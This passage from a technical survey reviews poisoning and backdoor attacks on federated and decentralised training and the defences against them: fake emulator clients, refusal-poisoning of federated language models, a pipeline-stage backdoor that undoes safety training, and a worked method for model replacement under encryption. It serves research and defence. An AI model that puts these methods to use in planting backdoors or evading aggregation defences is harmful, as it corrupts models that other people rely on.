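The organisations' customers, by contrast, can supply false data but do not receive the model. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested attacks of this kind by simulating 50 organisations and having a small percentage of their customers submit poisoned data. They either spread these customers evenly over the organisations or concentrated them in a few. The attacks had a negligible effect in both cases, even with plain averaging. When the attackers were spread evenly, honest customers outnumbered them within each organisation. When they were concentrated, honest organisations outnumbered the poisoned ones.

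### Clients that need no break-in

Cao and Gong argue that an attacker doesn't have to compromise real phones. One computer can run many copies of an Android emulator, a program that imitates a phone. The attacker fully controls each copy and doesn't have to hide from a phone's owner or a malware scanner. If the server accepts these fake clients, it sends them the global model too.

They tested this with 1,000 genuine clients. Under plain averaging, 10 fake clients reduced the model to random guessing on all three datasets, and sending random noise worked just as well. Under a trimmed mean, their attack, which pulls the global model towards a useless one, lowered accuracy on purchase data by 32% with 100 fake clients and 49% with 250. Sending noise or reversing the model's last change lowered it by at most 4% with 100 fake clients. When they added a size limit to the trimmed mean on clothing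 images, the best accuracy under attack at any limit was 68%, compared with 85% for a model with neither the attack nor the limit.

These results are consistent with the finding that norm-bounding works against attackers who control few clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues also found effective attacks on norm-bounding when the attacker controlled 10% of clients. The dispute is about whether an attacker could control that many clients.

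*Fake or Compromised?* compares the cost of compromising real clients with the cost of creating fake ones. It assumes that a hijacked camera or router costs $1 and that one in 100 runs the target application. The attacker must therefore buy 100 devices to get one with real data, but can turn any device into a fake client. The table shows the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model when the attacker controls 10% of about 1,000 clients and the system uses norm-bounding.

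| Compromised clients | Fake clients | Cost | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 112 | $112 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 110 | $111 | 49.5% |
| 3 | 108 | $300 | 46.2% |
| 5 | 106 | $500 | 44.8% |
| 100 | 0 | $10,000 | 41.7% |

In the middle rows, the attacker trains a generative model on data from the few real clients and gives the fake clients synthetic images. Under the median rule, with 20% malicious clients, fake clients alone reduced accuracy to 32.8%. Adding one compromised client reduced it to 13.3%, and 200 compromised clients, at a cost of $20,000, reduced it to 10.6%. All of these attackers received the same global models, so seeing more of the model does not explain the differences. Real data probably helped, but the attackers with real or synthetic data also used a stronger method than those with only fake clients.

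The prices are low partly because the system is small. To make up 10% of a system with a million genuine clients, an attacker would need about 111,000 fake ones, and for Gboard about 111 million. *Fake or Compromised?* accepts that large numbers of fake clients cannot enter Gboard or Siri, but considers systems built on third-party software more vulnerable. But Xie and colleagues, whose PoisonedFL attack also relies on fake clients, give Google's next-word prediction as an example of a system that an attacker could enter with emulators.

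Neither side has settled this with evidence from a deployed system. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems prevent mass registration, and say that an operator facing millions of fake accounts should fix its device checks before using federated learning. To support their conclusion, they would have to show how many emulated phones get past those checks and that smaller operators have similar protection. Cao and Gong would have to show that enough fake clients can register in a real system and keep taking part without the operator noticing.

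An attacker who only wants to read the model needs far fewer clients. In a system with a million clients that selects 5,000 per round, about 139 fake clients would be enough to receive the model in half the rounds. They would make up 0.014% of the population, so a size limit on updates would leave them little direct influence. But they could pass the model to someone who controls the data on many more phones, which would make that person a white-box data poisoner. Shejwalkar and colleagues dismissed this kind of attacker as impractical and did not test it.

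### Backdoors under random selection

Chen and colleagues examined the backdoor attacks that the production study left out. They built TFLlib, a framework that simulates federated learning under more realistic conditions, and used it to test six attacks on images, text and tables. The server selected ten of the 100 clients at random each round. Between 1% and 10% of the clients were malicious, and these could share information with one another but could not see honest clients' updates.

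Many earlier experiments placed a fixed number of attackers in every round. Chen and colleagues calculate that an attacker would have to control about 70 of the 100 clients to be 99% sure of having at least four among the ten selected. But their own attackers still saw the model often. A single malicious client would be selected in one round in ten, and with ten malicious clients, at least one would be selected in about two rounds out of three. In the handwriting test, the attacker with 0.01% of the clients would take part in only about one round in 200.

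They compared an ideal setting with a practical one, in which clients had different kinds of data, trained for different lengths of time and sometimes lost their connection. They measured each backdoor's average success over the last tenth of training, and how much it varied. In the ideal setting, several attacks worked almost every time on many datasets. In the practical setting, the results depended much more on the data:

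- On hospital records, an attack that uses rare inputs as its trigger still worked consistently. Three others were much less successful: model replacement, an attack that divides the trigger among several clients, and one that targets parameters honest clients seldom change.
- On purchase records, the divided trigger worked well at one percentage of malicious clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point. Model replacement was largely ineffective.
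- On CIFAR-10, film reviews and news articles, several attacks were still highly successful, though some fluctuated a great deal from round to round on CIFAR-10.

Adding malicious clients did not always make an attack stronger. Chen and colleagues plot the results as curves without giving figures for the size of the declines, so the experiment supports a general warning better than a numerical correction to earlier work. They also changed several conditions at once, which makes it impossible to tell how much random selection contributed.

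Their rules may also explain why model replacement did badly. The rules bar attackers from enlarging their updates, on the grounds that this visibly harms the model, but model replacement works by enlarging updates. The paper does not give the scaling used for each attack. If the ban applied to model replacement, it removed the attack's main advantage over data poisoning without changing how much of the model the attacker could see.

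### What the available software protects

Chen and colleagues also surveyed 14 federated learning platforms, nine from industry and five from universities. All offer plain averaging, and 11 list no defence against poisoning. The other three, IBM's platform, Alibaba's platform and Flower, offer Krum or similar rules. Five of the nine industrial platforms do not offer secure aggregation, so a server running them could inspect individual updates.

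The survey probably understates the protection in some systems. Twelve platforms offer differential privacy, which adds noise to hide any one person's contribution. It usually also limits the size of each update, so an operator that turns it on for privacy may get a form of norm-bounding too. But a platform's list of features doesn't show which ones operators use, and six of the 14 platforms only simulate federated learning.

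Most of the listed privacy techniques protect the clients' data but do not stop a client from reading the model it trains. Huawei's platform is the only one listed with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that could hide the model from the device's owner.

### Language models trained by many parties

Federated training of a language model often starts from a public base model, so outsiders can already download most of its parameters. The clients typically leave these unchanged and train a small addition called a LoRA adapter. For a parameter matrix $W$, the adapted version is

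$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are much smaller matrices. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16 has 131,072, or 0.8% as many. A client sends the server only its changes to $B$ and $A$. An outsider who knows the base model therefore lacks only the current adapter, which every selected client receives.

*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes an attack on this kind of training. Malicious clients train on examples in which the model refuses to discuss a chosen topic, and the combined model learns to refuse too. The experiments combined adapter updates from ten clients per round and varied the share of malicious clients from 1% to 20%, with both data and model poisoning. At 20%, the model also became less helpful and less safe because the refusals displaced ordinary and safety examples, so an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed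 has a reason to use fewer clients.

*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) also finds federated language models highly susceptible to malicious clients, but reports that a server can tell malicious adapter updates from honest ones without seeing the clients' data. Secure aggregation would prevent this by hiding individual updates from the server. Irregular participation hinders defenders as well as attackers. *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* (2026) argues that detectors that track each client over time fail when devices take part only occasionally, and proposes training several small models on overlapping groups of clients and looking for unusual differences between them.

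Some damage requires no attacker. *FedDetox* (2026) warns that clients' everyday text, such as emotionally charged emails, can severely weaken a small language model's safety training when clients use it to teach the model which answers people prefer. Hiding the model from these clients would not help, because the damage doesn't require them to read the parameters or write their own updates.

In other systems, the participants divide up the model. With pipeline parallelism, each participant holds a few successive layers and passes its results to the next. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, gave an attacker control of one intermediate stage, but not the rest of the model or the dataset. The attacker's backdoor lowered the share of responses in line with the model's safety training from 80% to 6% when a trigger word was present. The attack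 still succeeded in 60% of cases after further safety training on the finished model. An attacker can therefore do serious harm without seeing the whole model, if it can change part of it directly. Ersoy and colleagues don't test whether seeing the other layers would have made the attack stronger.

An open training project could expose even more by letting anyone download the current weights. An attacker who contributed only data would then be a white-box data poisoner. The operator could still restrict who sends updates and how large they are. If it published new weights only occasionally, outsiders would have white-box access only to an outdated model between releases.

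There is little evidence yet from open systems in real use. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) studies attacks on decentralised reinforcement learning, in which participants help a language model learn from scored answers. It identifies a few test deployments, but no active system that paid participants.

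## Ways to withhold the model from participants

An operator could try to limit a federated client to the role of a centralized data supplier, who contributes to training without seeing the model. The operator would have to hide the parameters from the client, which encryption can do, and stop it from sending arbitrary updates. Attestation, in which a device's hardware certifies that it ran the prescribed program, can prevent such updates. A client under both restrictions can still train on false data.

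| | Client can send any update | Client can send only what the prescribed program produces |
|---|---|---|
| Client can read the parameters | Ordinary federated learning: model poisoning with the current model in view | Attested training: data poisoning designed on the current model |
| Client cannot read them | Encrypted training without checks: model poisoning without feedback | Training sealed inside trusted hardware: blind data poisoning |

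### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation leaves the client in the top left cell. In one version, clients hide their updates with random numbers that cancel out in the total. If one client adds 57 to its update and another subtracts 57, the server can read neither update but still gets the right sum. Another version uses homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The survey *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024) describes how the server combines the encrypted updates and the clients then decrypt the new global model to continue training. *HADES* (Kaynak, Bayramoglu and Sav, 2026) points out that secure aggregation protects privacy only against the server.

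The server has to defend the model but now receives only the sum of the clients' updates. If nine clients send +1 and an attacker sends −400, the server gets −391. It can tell that something is wrong, but without the individual updates it cannot identify the attacker or apply Krum or a trimmed mean. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* lists the conflict between protecting participants' identities and detecting adversaries among them as an area for further research.

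Trusted hardware on the server could ease the conflict. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) describes a form of secure aggregation in which clients encrypt their updates for an enclave, a protected area of the server's processor. The enclave handles each update separately, so it could run a trimmed mean and release only the result, keeping individual updates hidden from the operator. Clients would still see as much of the model as before.

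### Trusted hardware on the client

Enclaves can also run on the clients' own devices. *Differentially private cross-silo federated learning* (2020) distinguishes three guarantees enclaves aim to provide. Confidentiality means nobody outside can read the computation, integrity means nobody outside can influence it, and attestation means the enclave can prove the computation ran there. An attestation report typically contains a hash of the running code, signed with a key that the hardware's manufacturer has endorsed. The server can compare this hash with the hash of the program it sent.

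Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, use attestation without hiding the model. Their system, Sentinel, works as follows:

1. The operator adds monitoring code to the training program.
2. The server sends each client the global model and a new random number, which prevents the client from reusing an old report.
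3. As the client trains, a recorder in the enclave logs the order of the program's steps and how the program uses the data, parameters, gradients and loss.
4. The enclave signs the log together with the update and the random number.
5. The server compares the log with the program's expected behaviour and discards the update if they don't match.

In eight backdoor tests with 100 clients, Sentinel reduced the attack's success rate to 0%. FLTrust, which compares updates with one the server computes from clean data, left success rates of 0.1% to 49.5%. On Raspberry Pi computers, attestation made training 8.7% to 20% slower and increased memory use by less than 1%.

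However, the attackers in these tests redirected the program or overwrote its variables during training, which is what Sentinel monitors. The server has no reference for what a client's private photographs should look like, so it cannot detect whether the owner mislabelled them before training began. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Sentinel does not directly defend against attacks through a device's sensors or other physical inputs.

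A Sentinel client can also read the global model and use it to design harmful images before loading its dataset. This makes it a white-box data poisoner, though a more limited one than the attacker in Bouaziz and colleagues' experiments. That attacker designed new images before every training step, while a Sentinel client can change its dataset only between rounds of training.

*SecFL* (2021) aims to provide confidentiality as well as integrity by running each client's training entirely inside an enclave. A separate component, which the clients can check by attestation, controls access to the global model, the code and the data. If the enclave works as intended, the client cannot read the model or write its own update, which leaves only blind data poisoning. Mondal, More and colleagues (2021) state that *Flatee*, a similar framework, does not natively solve data poisoning.

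According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), running all of training inside an enclave can add substantial overhead on current hardware, which has to encrypt and decrypt the data that passes in and out. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) reports modest overhead for a method in which an ordinary graphics processor does the training and an enclave on the main processor checks the work. However, the graphics processor is outside the enclave, so this method doesn't hide the model from the machine's owner.

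Phones have the further problem of limited memory. Queyrut, Bromberg and Schiavoni (2023), in *Pelta*, note that an enclave in ARM's TrustZone, a common technology on phones, may have only 30 MB, while large transformer models often exceed 500 MB. Pelta therefore hides only the first layers. It is a defence against evasion, in which a client uses its copy of the model to design pictures that fool other people's copies. To design such a picture $x$, the attacker needs the slope of the loss with respect to its pixels:

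$$\frac{dL}{dx} = \Big(\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}\Big)^{\top}\frac{dL}{du}$$

where $u$ is the output of the hidden layers. The attacker can calculate the second factor but not the first. Queyrut and colleagues tested Pelta on a pair of image models, hiding 0.35% of one and 0.004% of the other, which took about 29 MB. Accuracy on the attacker's pictures rose from 27.2% to 98.8%. They did not measure how much Pelta slowed the device.

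Queyrut and colleagues also assumed that the client follows the training protocol, so their result provides little evidence about poisoning. A model poisoner can still read and change more than 99% of the parameters. The chain rule works backwards from the output, so the attacker can calculate how to alter the later layers without knowing the first ones. Pelta might hinder a data poisoner that designs small pixel changes, because that attacker also needs the missing factor, but they did not test this.

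Their evasion attacker was also fairly weak because it filled in the missing factor with a random transformation. They acknowledge that an attacker could instead train a substitute for the hidden layers, or exploit parameters that many models share. If the operator started from a public model, the attacker may already have a good approximation of what the enclave hides.

All these methods rely on hardware the attacker possesses. *Differentially private cross-silo federated learning* warns against accepting manufacturers' assurances uncritically, and cites attacks that ran arbitrary code or extracted secrets through side channels, such as the timing of a computation.

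### Training on an encrypted model

With homomorphic encryption, a client can train a model without decrypting it. The clients split the decryption key among themselves, so no single client can read the parameters. Kaynak and colleagues identify POSEIDON as the first system to train neural networks this way in federated learning and say it takes hours to days.

A client that cannot read the model can still calculate with it. Suppose ten clients train a model with one parameter, which stands at 2 in encrypted form, and the honest updates cancel out. The attacker wants the parameter to be 5. It encrypts the number 5 with the public key, subtracts the encrypted parameter and multiplies by ten:

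$$10\cdot\big(\text{Enc}(5)-\text{Enc}(\theta_t)\big) = \text{Enc}\big(10\,(5-\theta_t)\big)$$

When the server averages the updates, the parameter becomes 5, although the attacker never learned that it was 2. The same arithmetic should work for a backdoor. The client trains the encrypted model on backdoor examples, subtracts the encrypted global model and scales up the difference. A client with only a surrogate cannot do this because it has no copy of the real parameters, not even an encrypted one.

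Encryption alone therefore does not rule out model replacement, but it does prevent the attacker from testing whether the backdoor works, measuring the malicious update against a size limit, or comparing successive global models. Kaynak and colleagues do not claim to stop such an attack, because their security model assumes that every party follows the protocol and only tries to learn the other parties' data.

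HADES encrypts only part of the model to reduce overhead. It splits the input into two sets of features and trains a separate network on each, keeping only one of the networks encrypted. It combines the two networks' predictions to train the encrypted one. A malicious client can inspect and alter the unencrypted network just as it could in ordinary federated learning.

HADES is still slow. With ten clients and ten passes over a set of handwritten digits, training a network with no hidden layers took each client about 4.3 hours when 256 of the 784 features were encrypted. Encrypting only 64 features and processing four images at a time reduced this to one hour. In a separate test with a hidden layer, in which Kaynak and colleagues only simulated the encryption, HADES reached 94.99% accuracy, compared with 95.00% for a centrally trained model without encryption.

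An encrypted model is also harder to defend. Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection*, point out that the operator cannot easily decide when to stop training or detect a client whose updates harm the model. They propose occasionally releasing a copy of the global model with random noise added to protect privacy, while the encrypted training continues without the noise. On handwriting data, their final model had a test loss of 1.09, compared with 2.37 for a system that added noise to the clients' updates in every round.

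These copies are public, so the attacker can also inspect them. Each release gives it white-box access to an outdated, noisy version of the model. If the operator checks the model more often, the attacker gets more recent copies.

### Holding only part of the model

An operator can also divide the model so that no participant has all of it. In split learning, a client runs the first layers on its own data and sends the results to a server, which runs the rest. In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different data about the same people, such as a bank's and a shop's records of their shared customers. Each party processes its own data with its own part of the model.

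A split-learning client can't read the server's layers, but it can send any values in place of its honest results. To let the client train its own layers, the server normally returns the gradient of the loss with respect to each value the client sent. If the gradient for one value is 0.8, raising that value by 0.1 would raise the loss by about 0.08. The client therefore learns which changes would do harm without seeing the server's parameters, and it does so after every batch instead of once per round.

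In pipeline-parallel training, where each participant holds a few successive layers, an attacker could collect the whole model by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, prevent this by regularly changing the parameters on both sides of each boundary between participants. If $V$ is the last matrix of one participant's layers and $U$ the first matrix of the next participant's, they choose a random invertible matrix $T$ and replace

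$$V \leftarrow VT, \qquad U \leftarrow T^{-1}U$$

The product $VU$ stays the same, and so does the model's output. Suppose the first participant multiplies its input by 2 and the second by 3, for a product of 6. With $T=5$, the first now multiplies by 10 and the second by 0.6, and the product is still 6. An attacker that combined the old 2 with the new 0.6 would get 1.2 instead of 6.

Long and colleagues derive approximate formulas for the attacker's chance of collecting a complete, working model. If the attacker controls 1% of the computers and the model has four parts with two copies of each, its chance over 25 periods is about 6% without the changes and 0.03% with them. The method added 1.6% to training time and less than 1% to memory use. After 10,000 changes, two small language models performed practically as well as before. Repairing a model assembled from mismatched parts took at least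 60% as much training text as training one from scratch.

The aim is to stop participants from taking the model and using it without paying. Long and colleagues assume that most participants are honest, and their method does not restrict what a participant does to its own layers. Ersoy and colleagues' attacker planted a backdoor from one intermediate stage. Changing the boundaries would not remove it, because the changes preserve whatever the model computes, including the backdoor.

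### Exchanging predictions

Clients can also send predictions instead of parameters. *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (2024) studies a system in which clients train on their own data, then predict the labels of a shared public dataset. The server trains its model on that dataset using the clients' predictions. Clients start each round from the server's parameters, so they can still see the model. To hide it, the server would have to return only the combined predictions.

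This system does restrict write access. For each picture, a client must send a probability for every class, and these must add up to 1. If nine honest clients give a picture a 90% chance of showing a cat and the server averages the predictions, a malicious tenth client can lower the average to 81% by sending 0%, but no further. A client that sends parameters has no such built-in limit.

Within that limit, a malicious client can send any probabilities, whether or not a model produced them, and so teach the server wrong labels for the public pictures. A backdoor is probably harder to plant if its trigger never appears in the public data, because the client has no predictions to send for examples containing it. The method also needs a suitable public dataset, and anyone who can add examples to that dataset can poison it directly.

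### Training without a server

Without a server, participants must check one another's updates, which could show an attacker much more than a federated client normally sees. *PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) limits this exposure. In its simulation, 20 participants train a model on medical images, and each sends its update to only four to six others for checking. A public ledger contains a hash of every update and four numbers that summarise its size, but none of its parameters.

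Each participant must publish a hash of its update before anyone reveals an update. An attacker who then sees the honest updates cannot change its own, because the new version would not match the published hash.

This protection is important when attackers work together. If four of the 20 participants collude, and each update goes to five randomly chosen checkers, the four will together see about three quarters of the honest updates. The attackers see these updates too late to use them in the current round, but can use them to plan the next one.

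All participants still train the current global model, so they can read its parameters and subtract each global model from the next, as they could in ordinary federated learning. PoCQ weights each accepted update by its sender's reputation, which anyone can recalculate from the public votes. An attacker therefore knows the weights it needs to work out the others' average update, whereas a client in ordinary federated learning often does not.

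To test PoCQ under harder conditions, Abed and colleagues let attackers using the three most sophisticated attacks see every honest update before choosing their own. They did not measure how much the restricted view weakens an attack. When participants had different kinds of data, PoCQ rejected 93% of updates with added random noise and 91% of updates with reversed signs. It rejected none from Little is Enough, which imitates the spread of honest updates. These updates were closer to the typical direction than the honest ones were. However, with four attackers and no defence, this attack lowered accuracy only from 77.6% to 77.0%.

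The protocol added about 8% to the time per round. Limiting who sees the updates also restricts defenders, because Krum, the trimmed mean and the median all need one party to see every update. In PoCQ, each checker can judge an update only against the handful of others it holds.
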